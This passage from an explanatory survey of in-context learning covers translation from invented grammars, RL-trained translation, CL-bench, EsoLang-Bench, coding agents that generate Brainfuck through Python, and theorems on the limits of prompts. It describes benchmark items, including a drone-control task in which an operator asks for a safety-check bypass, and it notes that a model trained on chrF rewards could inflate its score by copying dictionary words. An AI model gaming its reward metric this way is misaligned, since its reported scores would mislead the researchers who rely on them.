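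These results show that a strong model can translate from a description alone, at least when the description is short and precise. The larger grammars appear to add mainly vocabulary, and GPT-5's most common errors were choosing the wrong word, leaving a word untranslated and omitting a word. Much of the decline on large grammars may therefore come from the difficulty of finding a few entries among thousands, rather than from more complicated grammar.

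Gemma 3, a family of smaller open models from Google, got no translations right in the main experiment, but with the smallest grammar, the version with 12 billion weights produced all the right words in the wrong order a third of the time. When the two languages had the same word order, it translated 37% of sentences correctly with a grammar of 46 rules. It could look up words in the grammar but could not follow the ordering rules. Petty and colleagues conclude that differences in word order have little effect, which is true of GPT-5 but not of the smaller models. GPT-5 nano's accuracy on the smallest grammars fell from 89% to 12% when the verb had to move to the end.

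Unfamiliar writing systems also caused errors. GPT-5 did best when the second language used the Latin alphabet and worse when it used Cyrillic or Hebrew. When the Hebrew included vowel marks, the model got nothing right at any grammar size, even though the prompt contained every word it needed.

Exact answers also let us check how generous the usual scores are. With the largest grammar, GPT-5 mini translated 1.3% of sentences correctly but scored 44 on chrF++. This is a reason not to read a score of 59 as meaning that about 59% of sentences are right. The comparison with Kalamang is only rough, because Kalamang has real words and allows more than one good translation.

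Petty and colleagues present their findings as tempering those of Aycock and colleagues. The two sets of results are compatible, since GPT-5 is a much newer model than Gemini 1.5 Flash and a list of exact rules is easier to apply than a scholarly book. Petty and colleagues regard their scores as an upper limit for this part of translation, because every word in the invented languages had a direct counterpart and no sentence required knowledge of the situation. The procedure was also not entirely new, since computer scientists use much the same notation to define programming languages.

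Explanations in ordinary linguistic terms depend even more on what a model already knows. In *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs*, Taguchi and Sproat (2025) had models rewrite English sentences to fit a stated grammar. In a verb-first grammar, for example, "the cat caught the fish" should become "caught the cat the fish". Models did better with patterns common in the world's languages than with rare ones. In early tests they also struggled when one prompt contained all the rules, so the researchers began changing one feature at a time. GPT-5, by contrast, handled the very rare object-verb-subject order about as well as common ones. The formal rules may have helped, because they spell out the order, so the model doesn't need to know a grammatical term.

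### Teaching a language or teaching a skill

Developers can train models to make better use of such materials. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on several varieties of Romansh, a language of Switzerland, and seven other languages with little written material. Each prompt supplied dictionary entries, a few translated sentences and, where available, two passages from a grammar. The model wrote out its reasoning and then a translation.

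The training used reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. The model produced several translations for each prompt, and each received its chrF score as a reward. The method then compared each reward $r_i$ with the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the average reward for that prompt and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. Training made translations with a positive $A_i$ more probable and those with a negative one less so. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of the model by ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of the reference translation itself.

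The table gives average chrF scores for Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights. The new languages are Kalamang, Dinka, Wolof, Guarani and Kachin, none of which appeared in this training.

| Training | New languages, with material | New languages, without | Trained Romansh, with material | Trained Romansh, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 18 | 13 | 34 | 22 |
| Supervised | 9 | 14 | 60 | 46 |
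| Reinforcement learning | 27 | 12 | 52 | 30 |

Supervised training mostly taught the model Romansh. The model kept much of its advantage in Romansh when the researchers took away the dictionary and sentences, but on the new languages this material made its performance worse. Reinforcement learning also taught the model some Romansh, since its score without the material rose from 22 to 30. On the new languages, though, the advantage from reinforcement learning disappeared without the material, so the gain must have come from using the material better, which is meta-learning with languages as the tasks.

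A further experiment on translation into Kalamang separates the effect of practising translation from the effect of practising with the material. With the full material in the test prompt, the untrained model scored 26. A model trained without the material scored 28, and one trained with it scored 35. Most of the improvement therefore depended on practice with the material.

The skill seems to consist mainly of using dictionaries and examples. When the researchers left one kind of material out of both training and testing, the score for translating into Kalamang fell by 8 points without the dictionary, 7 without the example sentences and only 1.5 without the grammar passages. But this was a poor test of explanations, because the system chose the two grammar passages by how much of their text matched the sentence being translated, so they may not have explained the rule it needed.

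Marmonier and colleagues worked more directly on learning from explanations, by fine-tuning a model on written-out reasoning about invented languages. This improved its translations considerably, but the benefit carried over poorly to more complex grammar and to unfamiliar types of features. It is still unclear whether rewards would teach a model to learn from explanations better than worked reasoning does, because Šnajdr and colleagues included dictionary entries and translated sentences in their main training prompts.

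The reinforcement-learning gains also call for caution because chrF was both the reward and the measure of success. A model could raise its score by copying dictionary forms into its answer without getting the sentence right, and no human judges checked the translations. A language also counted as "new" if it was absent from this round of training, even if the model had seen it in pretraining, as it probably had with Guarani. A sample translation from Kalamang suggests that the model learned to do more than copy words. It produced "Nina Ruslan speaks a strong word" without the material, but with the material it produced "Granny Ruslan's grandmother is still strong", which matched the reference exactly.

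## How well do models apply rules that are new to them?

An invented grammar consists entirely of rules in the same form, whereas a product manual or legal code mixes rules with facts and exceptions, and the reader has to work out which ones apply. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from Tencent and Fudan University, built the CL-bench benchmark to test whether models can learn from such mixed material.

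### Five hundred contexts

Specialists wrote or adapted 500 contexts so that models would be unlikely to know the content from pretraining. Some are fictional, such as an invented country's legal system with its own precedents. Others change real material, such as a scientific definition, or use niche and very recent documents. Each context took about 20 hours of expert work. The specialists also wrote 1,899 tasks and 31,607 yes-or-no checks, about 17 per task, which GPT-5.1 uses to grade the answers.

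In one task, the model's context contains the manual for software that controls delivery drones. The model must turn an operator's requests into commands, using only the functions in the manual and refusing anything unsafe. The operator wants drone D-998 to carry hazardous material to Sector 4 in gusty wind, and tells the model to bypass the safety checks with `force_launch_override()`, a function that isn't in the manual. The model should refuse to use it and offer a complete, permitted sequence of commands, including a mandatory request for airspace. Gemini 3 Pro refused correctly, but it left out the airspace request and didn't fill in the drone's number or the destination. It failed the task because it passed only two of the four grading checks.

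Dou and colleagues sorted the contexts into four categories and tested ten models.

| Category | Example of a context | Tasks | Average of ten models | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | An invented legal system | 663 | 18% | 25% |
| Rule systems | A new game or programming language | 566 | 17% | 24% |
| Procedures | The drone manual | 471 | 19% | 24% |
| Discovery and simulation | Measurements of a moving electron | 199 | 12% | 18% |

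GPT-5.1 had the best overall score, 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1%. The average was 17.2%. All ten models date from 2025, so these scores don't show the limit of current models.

Scores were lowest in the category where the model had to work out a law from data instead of applying a stated one. This difference resembles the one between learning from demonstrations and learning from an instruction. But the contexts in this category were also the longest, averaging about 16,700 tokens, compared with 8,300 to 12,200 in the other categories. Most models solved 25–35% of tasks with contexts under 4,000 tokens and only 5–10% with contexts over 32,000, so length may explain part of the gap.

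Models also did better on some kinds of rules than on others. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks that involved looking up and applying regulations, and GPT-5.1 solved over 40%. Most models scored below 15% on invented mathematics.

Dou and colleagues also classified the failures. Depending on the model, 55–66% of failed answers ignored something in the context, 60–66% misapplied something in it, and 33–46% broke a formatting rule. Many answers failed in more than one of these ways. The better models ignored less of the context than the weaker ones but misapplied it about as often.

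### What a score of 24% means

CL-bench gives no partial credit, so a model must pass every check to solve a task. If a model passes each check with probability $p$, and the checks are independent, it solves a task with $n$ checks with probability

$$p^n, \qquad\text{for example}\qquad 0.92^{17} \approx 0.24$$

On that assumption, a model could get 92% of the details right and still score about the same as GPT-5.1. The low scores would then be due more to the grading than to any failure to learn.

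The checks are far from independent, however. Wizwand's *Agentic Long-context Reasoning on CL-bench (test)*, an online table of results from May 2026, lists a system built on GPT-5-mini that passed 63% of checks and solved 26% of tasks. If each task had 17 independent checks, the system would have solved fewer than one task in 2,000. The checks it passed must have been concentrated in certain tasks. If tasks had similar numbers of checks, it passed only about half the checks on the tasks it failed, so most of its failures were not near misses. GPT-5.1 may have a different pattern, but strict grading alone is unlikely to explain its score.

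Some failures are still poor evidence of how well a model learns. In the electron task, a model received an electron's positions over time and had to find the angle at which the electron had entered a magnetic field. GPT-5.2 calculated the angle correctly but failed because it did not justify the field direction it had assumed or give the units of the positions. The instructions asked for a brief justification, so the failure is real.

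Grading errors also matter more when one failed check fails the whole answer. If GPT-5.1 wrongly rejected 1% of satisfied checks, a perfect answer with 17 checks would fail about 16% of the time. Dou and colleagues compared GPT-5.1's grading with that of two other models and had people review 100 graded answers. Agreement was above 90% in both cases, which is more reassuring about individual checks than about whole tasks. When models solve about a fifth of the tasks, a grader that failed every answer would still be right about 80% of the time.

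There is no human score for comparison, so it is unclear how far 24% is below what a careful reader would achieve. A human score would be hard to get because the people who wrote the contexts already know the answers, and other people may lack the background to use a manual or legal code properly.

A companion benchmark, *CL-bench Life* (2026), uses messier material. Its contexts cover social communication, fragmented or revised information, and records of people's behaviour, according to the research group Epoch AI. It has 405 tasks, with 5,348 checks in total. The best of ten models solved 19.3% of the tasks, and the average was 13.8%. Each task has about 13 checks on average, compared with 17 in CL-bench, so a longer list of requirements can't be the reason for the lower scores.

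To check novelty, Dou and colleagues removed the contexts from 1,000 tasks, and GPT-5.1 then solved only 0.9% of them. The answers clearly depend on the context, but a task can depend on its context without requiring the model to learn a rule. For example, one sample check is whether the answer gives a film's production budget as stated in a source, and to pass it a model only has to find a number. The drone task tests rule application better, because the manual describes each function separately and the model has to combine them for a request that the manual does not cover.

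### Programming in languages that few people use

Programs are easier to grade, because a computer can run them. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested models on 80 programming problems in five obscure languages. The problems ranged from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing sequence in a list. A solution had to produce exactly the right output on six tests.

The languages are awkward by design. Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks. Shakespeare programs look like plays, Befunge-98 programs run in changing directions across a grid, and Unlambda builds everything from a few basic functions. Brainfuck has eight commands, each a single character, that move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them. This Brainfuck program prints the letter A:

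```
++++++++[>++++++++<-]>+.
```

The first eight plus signs put 8 in the first cell. The part in brackets repeats until the first cell reaches zero, each time adding 8 to the second cell and eventually bringing it to 64. One more plus sign makes 65, the code for "A", and the full stop prints it. In Python, `print("A")` does the same.

Each prompt contained the language's full documentation. The best of the five models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the obscure languages, no model solved more than 9 of the 80 (11%) with any prompting method, and none solved any in Whitespace.

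Across all five models and five languages, adding three demonstrations raised the number of correct solutions only from 26 to 31 out of 2,000. Sharma and Chopra report an average gain of 0.8 percentage points, but their listed scores give about 0.3. Either gain is too small to distinguish from chance. Three demonstrations may be too few, since de Wynter found that accuracy kept improving with up to 50 or 100. Demonstrations may also help more when a language resembles a familiar one. Sharma and Chopra cite a 2025 study by Michael Wang and colleagues in which demonstrations raised accuracy in Pyth, a language derived from Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%.

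The failures differed between languages. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, at least 70% of GPT-5.4's programs broke the rules of the language and could not run. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, most of its programs were valid, but they often did the wrong thing. A typical mistake in Brainfuck was to use the memory cell next to the right one. The model had learned enough of the language to write valid code but could not keep track of what a long program would do.

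Sharma and Chopra also let the models see what happened when their programs ran, and gave them up to five attempts. GPT-5.4 then solved nine problems in Befunge-98 and five in Brainfuck, up from two in each. Having a second copy of the model comment on the errors did not improve the results further.

### When the model can test its own code

Three months later, the same group published a follow-up that makes these scores look very different, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026). They tested six coding agents, which are models connected to software that lets them edit files and run programs. Each agent worked through the 80 problems in a single session. It could run any number of programs, keep its files from one problem to the next, and submit up to three solutions per problem to the hidden tests. They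 left out Unlambda because its programs ran too slowly.

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (highest reasoning setting) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80% | 80% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70% | 80% | 15% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5% | 5% | 24.7% |
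| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5% | 11.3% |

The same agents' scores are much closer together on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real Python software. They all score between 73% and 80%, with Kimi K2.5 at 76.8%. An agent's skill in a familiar language is evidently a poor predictor of its performance in an unfamiliar one.

In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the two strongest agents often avoided writing the language themselves. They wrote a Python program that generated the code, a technique called metaprogramming. A very small generator might look like this:

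```
for letter in "HI":
    print("+" * ord(letter) + ".[-]")
```

This generator writes a Brainfuck program that prints "HI". For each letter, it writes the right number of plus signs, a full stop to print the letter, and `[-]` to set the cell back to zero. To print a different word, the agent only has to replace "HI". The agents' own generators were much larger, with reusable parts for arithmetic, memory and decimal numbers.

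On one Brainfuck problem, Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-character program directly, which failed. It then wrote a Python script to generate the Brainfuck code, although nothing in the prompt suggested this approach. The resulting 24,500-character program passed all six tests.

To find out how much the generators mattered, Sharma and colleagues repeated the test without allowing them. In Brainfuck, Opus 4.6 fell from 64 problems to 27 and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. Python itself was not essential, since GPT-5.4 solved 77 problems with generators written in JavaScript and 79 with ones in Rust. Together, the two studies show how much one model's score depended on what it could use:

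| What GPT-5.4 could use | Brainfuck problems solved (of 80) |
|---|---|
| Documentation | 2 |
| Documentation and three demonstrations | 2 |
| Documentation and error reports, up to five attempts | 5 |
| An agent's tools, writing Brainfuck directly | 29 |
| An agent's tools, with generators allowed | 79 |

The agents' set-up differed from the earlier one in several ways, so the jump from 5 to 29 doesn't show how much any single tool helped. But GPT-5.4 could clearly use Brainfuck's rules, despite its low scores in the first study. In that study, it had been trying to write long, fragile programs without enough chance to test them.

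The Whitespace results are harder to explain. No model solved any Whitespace problem in the first study, yet three agents solved all 80 in the second. Sharma and colleagues write in their main text that agents could often produce Whitespace directly, but their appendix says that it requires a generator because ordinary editing tools corrupt the invisible characters. If the appendix is right, part of the original difficulty may have been in producing the characters rather than in understanding the language.

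### Advice and working code

Feedback is useful only if the model can work out what to change, and it helped some agents much more than others. When Sharma and colleagues varied the number of test runs per problem from three to unlimited, Opus 4.6 improved in both Brainfuck and Befunge-98. Sonnet 4.6 improved only in Befunge-98, and Haiku 4.5 stayed near the bottom in both.

The weaker agents might have lacked the idea of using a generator or the ability to build one. To find out which, the researchers gave them written advice based mainly on Opus 4.6's sessions. The advice was to write a generator, build reusable parts, test the output, and fix the generator instead of the generated code. In another version, the researchers also provided a small library of working Python functions, without solutions to any of the problems.

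| Agent | Brainfuck: no help | Advice | Advice and library | Befunge-98: no help | Advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The advice had almost no effect, but with the library, Sonnet 4.6 matched Opus 4.6 in Brainfuck and beat it in Befunge-98. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the middle-ranking agents understood the general idea but could not build what they needed to carry it out.

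A correct description of a method may not help a model do the task if every step of the method is difficult. The library's functions already did some of the hardest work, such as printing decimal numbers, so the agents had less to learn and the library did not necessarily teach them more about Brainfuck. Haiku 4.5's scores show that the agents still had to combine the functions correctly.

### Reaching a new task through a familiar one

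One could reasonably object that an agent that generates Brainfuck from Python has shown only that it knows Python. The agent does most of its reasoning in a language it learned in training, and the Python program keeps track of the details that the model failed to handle when it wrote Brainfuck directly.

To write a Python program that generates correct Brainfuck code, the agent needs some working knowledge of Brainfuck's rules as well as Python. Those rules include what each command does to the current cell and when a loop stops. The agent could have learned them from training, the prompt or trial and error.

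Models also often use a familiar skill to learn a new one in the simpler experiments. For example, they learned arbitrary labels for reviews they could already classify, and the invented sorting rule depends on knowing the alphabet. If relying on a familiar skill meant that a task didn't count as learning, hardly anything adults learn would count either.

The detour puts the knowledge in a file, so an agent that has built a good generator can reuse it on the next problem instead of working out the same details again. The model and its files together have a skill that the model alone has only in part, as the drop from 79 problems to 29 indicates. The higher number is the relevant one for someone who needs working Brainfuck code, but the lower number is a better guide to how well the model itself can apply unfamiliar rules. Even the lower score includes the benefit of running tests.

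### Obscure and new

A model may already know an obscure language. Sharma and Chopra counted the projects tagged with each language on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 684,596 for Python, 2,028 for Brainfuck, 125 for Whitespace, 86 for Befunge-98, 25 for Unlambda and 11 for Shakespeare. Brainfuck has far fewer projects than Python, but easily enough for a model to have been trained on some of its code. In the follow-up, Sharma and colleagues say they do not claim the languages were formally outside the training distribution, because they could not inspect the training data of the strongest models.

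A language's rarity does not predict the scores well. Sonnet 4.6 solved 70% of the problems in Shakespeare but only 15% in Brainfuck, though Brainfuck has about 180 times as many projects. Every agent did at least as well in Whitespace as in Brainfuck. How awkward a language is to write seems to matter at least as much as how rarely the model has seen it. The perfect scores in Python show that the problems were easy, but they don't show how much of the difficulty in the other languages came from unfamiliarity and how much from awkwardness.

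There is better evidence that CL-bench's content is new, but its tasks still rely on familiar skills such as reading a manual or applying a statute. A cleaner test of learning a programming language would swap the meanings of Brainfuck's commands and put the new definitions in the prompt. The language would be as awkward as before, and a model that relied on the original meanings would write programs that failed.

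## What can no prompt make a fixed model do?

When a model fails at a task, a better prompt might have worked. Ruling that out requires a mathematical proof or an experiment small enough to test every prompt. Genewein and colleagues provide both kinds of evidence for the coin predictors described earlier, which learn in training to estimate a coin's bias from its flips.

### One coin or two

Genewein and colleagues ask when a prefix, meaning material placed before the input, can make an ideal Bayesian predictor do as well on a target task as a predictor designed for it. It always can if the target is a single task $\tau^*$ that had some probability in training. A long enough prefix $s$ then exists for which

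$$\xi(x_{1:N}\mid s)\approx P(x_{1:N}\mid \tau^*)$$

where $\xi$ is the ideal predictor and the right-hand side is the true probability of a sequence under the target task. Suppose training covered every bias equally and the target is a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. A prefix with 20 heads in 100 flips moves the first prediction from 0.50 to 0.21, and one with 200 heads in 1,000 moves it to 0.201. The longer prefix also makes the prediction steadier, because a few more flips hardly change the totals.

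Now suppose that each sequence comes from one of two equally likely coins, with biases of 0.2 and 0.8. No prefix makes the same predictor ideal for this target. The table shows the ideal predictions, followed by the predictor's probability of heads without a prefix and with two different prefixes.

| Predictor | Before any flips | After ten heads | After ten tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal for the two coins | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
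| Trained on every bias, no prefix | 0.50 | 0.917 | 0.083 |
| Same, after 50 heads in 100 flips | 0.50 | 0.545 | 0.455 |
| Same, after 80 heads in 100 flips | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

Ten heads make the 0.8 coin about a million times as likely as the other coin, so the right prediction is 0.80. Without a prefix, the predictor gives 11/12, which is too high, because it still assigns some probability to biases above 0.8. With the balanced prefix, it assigns nearly all its probability to a fair coin, and ten heads barely change its prediction. The last prefix works well for one of the two coins and very badly for the other.

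### Why evidence rarely splits a belief

To predict the two coins correctly, the predictor would need a posterior with two peaks, at 0.2 and 0.8, and nothing in between. With a flat prior, however, the posterior after $h$ heads in $n$ flips is proportional to $\tau^h(1-\tau)^{n-h}$, which has a single peak at $h/n$ and gets narrower as $n$ grows. Even a sequence of 50 heads and 50 tails wouldn't count as evidence for both coins, because a fair coin is about five billion times as likely to produce it as either of the two.

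There are exceptions. If training included only the two coins, a balanced prefix leaves the odds between them even. Evidence can also make a predictor less certain. Suppose 99% of training coins were fair and 1% always landed tails. After seven tails in a row, the probability that the coin always lands tails rises from 1% to about 56%. Genewein and colleagues point out that such prompts are unusual, and that on average more evidence reduces uncertainty. In both examples, the prior already consisted of two separate possibilities.

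They also describe a predictor that a prefix could set to any mixture of coins. Its training would have to include sequences whose opening flips serve as a program for computing the mixture, a requirement they call quite artificial. It is less artificial with language, because a prompt can simply state that a coin has a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8. A model that can solve probability problems might then answer 0.8 after ten heads. This would not contradict the theory, since solving a described problem would be a single task that training had covered. The coin predictor can't be given such a description because its only inputs are flips.

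Under the theory, prompting can also fail when a task is "substantially" novel, meaning that it requires behaviour unlike that of any predictor in the training mixture. For a coin predictor, a source that strictly alternates between heads and tails is such a task. After 100 alternating flips, the ideal coin predictor still gives heads a probability of 0.5, because it uses only the total numbers of heads and tails. A coin with a bias of exactly 0.2 isn't substantially novel, even if that value never came up in training.

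### Soft prompts and word prompts

A text prompt can use only the vectors the model has for the tokens in its vocabulary. A soft prompt uses vectors that gradient descent has tuned for the task while the model's weights stay fixed. These vectors need not correspond to any words.

In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) show that one soft vector can select many more behaviours than one token can. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, a one-token prompt can select at most $V$ behaviours, but there are $V^V$ ways to assign a one-token answer to every one-token question. They constructed a transformer in which a single soft vector can select any of these assignments. In LLaMA-7B, trying all 32,000 tokens as prompts produced 24,426 different continuations, while an incomplete search over one soft vector found 46,812.

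Genewein and colleagues compared ordinary prefixes with soft prompts on predicting coin flips. They adapted their LSTM and small transformer, both trained on coins of every bias, to each target using sequences of 50 flips. They then measured, on 2,048 sequences of 200 flips, how much worse the predictions were than those of a predictor given the coin's bias. For ordinary prefixes, they tried all 64 sequences of six flips. Each soft prompt had six vectors of 128 numbers.

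With the single 0.2 coin as the target, the soft prompt made both networks optimal, and it still worked well at 200 flips. Even the best ordinary prefix did not do this. Six flips are too little evidence to settle on 0.2. If one of the six is a head, an ideal predictor puts the probability of heads at 0.25, and two more heads would raise it to 0.4. The soft prompt can put the network's activations into a state that no six flips could produce.

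When the target was the two coins, soft prompts improved the predictions but did not make them optimal, and lengthening the prompts to 25 vectors helped only marginally. Tuning all the weights reached the optimum in both networks. LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the existing weights, also reached it in the transformer, the only network on which the researchers tried it.

This is probably because a prefix determines only the network's state when the first real flip arrives. The weights determine how each later flip changes that state and how the state becomes a prediction. A network that has learned to estimate any bias keeps adjusting its estimate, but for the two coins it should settle near 0.2 or 0.8 and stay there.

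This explanation isn't a proof, because the Bayesian theory doesn't strictly cover vectors that no flip could produce. In another experiment, the researchers tuned a soft prompt for a transformer with random, untrained weights. Its predictions for the two coins came close to optimal, though they deteriorated quickly beyond 50 flips. The same method had very little effect on an untrained LSTM. These results are a reason for caution, because what a soft prompt can do evidently depends on the network and its weights, not only on the training tasks.

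### What a prefix can change in attention

Petrov and colleagues found a different limit, in the attention formula itself. A prefix gives an attention head more tokens to attend to, but within a single layer it does not change how well the other tokens' keys match a query. If the prefix takes a share $\pi$, the share $\alpha_i$ of every other token becomes

$$\alpha_i' = (1-\pi)\,\alpha_i$$

and the head's output becomes

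$$\text{new output} = \pi\, v_{\text{prefix}} + (1-\pi)\,\text{old output}$$

where $v_{\text{prefix}}$ is the average of the prefix's values, weighted by attention. Suppose three input tokens have shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. If a prefix takes half the attention, they have 30%, 15% and 5%, and the first still gets twice as much as the second. Fine-tuning can reverse that order by changing how the head computes queries and keys. The limit applies to word prompts and soft prompts too, since a prefix in this analysis can supply any vectors at every layer.

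To test the consequences, the researchers trained a transformer with one layer and one head to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did correctly 91% of the time. Fine-tuning all the weights taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but tuning a prefix instead gave 0% accuracy. The head had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix could not change that order.

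Prefixes were much better at selecting a skill the model already had. Another small transformer learned four tasks, with nothing in the input to indicate which one to perform: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to each number and adding two. It performed each about a quarter of the time, but with a tuned prefix it performed the chosen task correctly 90–98% of the time.

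A deeper model, with 40 layers, learned the same four tasks. A prefix could then make it sort the numbers and add one to each with 93% accuracy, although this combination had not occurred in training. But when the task was to replace each number with how many times it appeared, accuracy was 1%. The model was large enough, since a transformer can solve this task exactly with two layers, but it had not learned to find and count matching numbers.

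The formula alone can't explain these results in a deep network. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that the fixed ratios hold only within one layer, because a prefix in a lower layer changes the queries, keys and values in higher ones. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes can change the attention patterns of large language models significantly, and suggests that rigid attention may not be why prefix-tuning performs poorly. Petrov and colleagues had acknowledged the effect on later layers, but argued that it is more restricted than what fine-tuning can do. The counting experiment supports their argument for one small model, but it is unclear how far the restriction extends in large models.

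### Prompts that can specify any function

About four months later, the same three researchers proved something that seems to contradict their first paper. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, showed that a single attention head with fixed weights can approximate any continuous function, given the right prefix. In their construction, the inputs are vectors of length one, and the prefix works like a table. It contains many sample points $p_k$ and the value of the desired function $f$ at each. For an input $x$, the head computes

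$$f(x)\approx \frac{\sum_k e^{\lambda\, x\cdot p_k}\, f(p_k)}{\sum_k e^{\lambda\, x\cdot p_k}}$$

This is the ordinary attention formula, with the sample points as keys and the function's values at those points as values. Points close to $x$ get most of the attention, and a larger $\lambda$ concentrates it further. More sample points give a better approximation. The input tokens only need to attend to the right part of the prefix. How they attend to one another can stay the same, so the two theorems do not conflict.

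The prefix may have to be extraordinarily long. In his thesis, Petrov (2025), in *Universal In-context Approximation*, gives an upper limit on the length needed for an error of $\epsilon$, which grows in proportion to

$$\epsilon^{-(10+14m+4m^2)}$$

where the inputs have $m+1$ numbers each. The theorem starts at $m=8$, where halving the error multiplies the limit by more than $10^{113}$. The true requirement may be much lower, as the formula may be far from tight. The head's weights also have a special form that the researchers chose by hand. Petrov suspects that even the best pretrained models fall short of universality, and he adds that anyone who could write out the whole function in a prompt could compute it without the model.

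Special weights aren't essential. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proves that one layer of attention with random weights can approximate any function that meets a certain smoothness condition. The method again takes a weighted average of known values, and the soft prompt has to contain the information about the function. This makes the result for the untrained coin predictor less surprising and shows why universality is poor evidence of learning from a few examples, since the prompt's designer here already knows the answers.

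### A prompt as a program

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved a similar result for prompts made of ordinary tokens. They constructed one transformer that can compute any computable function if the prompt contains a suitable program. The programs use two long tapes of zeros and ones and a handful of basic instructions. This one, paraphrased in words, reverses a single bit of input:

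```
0  move right on tape A
1  if the cell contains 1, go to line 4
2  write 1
3  if the cell contains 1, go to line 5
4  write 0
5  halt
```

The first line skips a marker that precedes each bit. If the bit is 0, line 2 writes 1 and line 3 jumps to the end. If the bit is 1, the program jumps to line 4, which writes 0.

The transformer carries out such a program by writing a record of each step, from which it can reconstruct the state of the tapes. The result depends on these intermediate steps, on exact arithmetic, and on "hardmax" attention, which gives all the attention to the best match. Real models use limited precision and softmax attention instead.

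In this construction, the weights contain an interpreter and the prompt supplies the program, so every program is a new input to one skill the model already has. The theorem does not establish whether a pretrained language model has learned a reliable interpreter of this kind, which is an empirical question.

### Prompts that are too short or too long

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for some sets of questions, no transformer with softmax attention can produce every possible set of answers using word prompts whose length is at most polynomial in the answers' length.

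Short prompts fail partly because there are too few of them. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, there are $10{,}000^{20}$ prompts of 20 tokens but $10{,}000^{1000}$ answers of 1,000 tokens, so nearly all the answers have no short prompt that would produce them. A short prompt can produce the first thousand prime numbers, but only if the model's weights can supply them. A short prompt's average effect also shrinks as the answer gets longer.

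Very long prompts have the opposite problem. If attention were spread evenly, a ten-token question after a million-token prompt would get 0.001% of it. Yu and colleagues proved that when a prompt is long enough compared with the question and answer, the model gives a particular answer nearly the same probability for any two questions of equal length that end in the same token. They call this the "prompt dominating answer phenomenon". The theorem does not give the prompt length at which this begins for a particular commercial model. Gemini 1.5 Pro could translate individual sentences with a whole Kalamang grammar in its prompt, so a book is evidently not too long for every model. In some transformers, prompts whose length is within a constant factor of the answer's can avoid both problems.

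These limits seem to conflict with Qiu and colleagues' theorem, but the two results are about different kinds of transformer. Yu and colleagues' transformers use softmax, which spreads attention ever more thinly over a long prompt, while Qiu's uses hardmax, which can pick out one token among any number. Qiu's transformer can also write intermediate steps before its answer, whereas Yu and colleagues require theirs to answer directly. Yu and colleagues explain the conflict by noting that Qiu's transformer is specially constructed. That matters less than the type of attention and can't be the whole explanation, because their own theorem covers every transformer of the type they define, including constructed ones.

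### What counts as substantially new?

Genewein and colleagues concede that it may be hard to say which tasks are substantially new to a large model, because nobody knows its training distribution explicitly and it may be able to carry out sophisticated algorithms. A task can have new content without being substantially new. The invented grammars that GPT-5 translated had new words and rules, but GPT-5 could apparently already apply written rules. The 12-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 often found the right words but put them in the wrong order. Reordering words by rule may have been substantially new to that model, or just too difficult.

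The counting experiment suggests a way to tell these apart. A researcher could tune the best soft prompt for a task, then tune a similar number of the model's weights on the same examples. If only the second method works, the network is capable of the task but lacks a skill that a prompt can draw on. Petrov reports that LoRA easily learned new tasks that prefixes with the same number of adjustable values could not. The test should also specify whether the model may write intermediate steps or run programs, since GPT-5.4 went from solving 2 problems in Brainfuck to solving 79 when it had an agent's tools.

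Failing to find a prompt that works doesn't prove that none exists. Yu and colleagues showed that deciding whether any word prompt within a length limit is good enough is NP-complete, even for one question and one answer, so no known method can decide this efficiently in every case.

The claim that no prompt can teach a substantially new task is circular if a task counts as substantially new whenever prompts fail. It is informative only when other evidence shows that the task is new. In the sorting experiments, that evidence came from the training data, which the researchers had generated themselves. To test the claim on a large language model, a developer would have to leave an entire kind of task out of pretraining and then try to teach it by prompt.

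## How does what is learned from a prompt generalise?

No prompt covers every case, so a model has to apply what it learns to questions the prompt doesn't answer directly. If a prompt includes the fact that Ann is taller than Bob, the model should be able to infer that Bob is shorter, but it should not start answering questions about cooking as if it were Ann. Researchers have studied both the conclusions a model should draw from a prompt and the changes in behaviour a prompt should not cause. For the conclusions, it is natural to compare prompting with fine-tuning, because a developer can put the same facts into the prompt or into the weights.

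### Facts that work in only one direction

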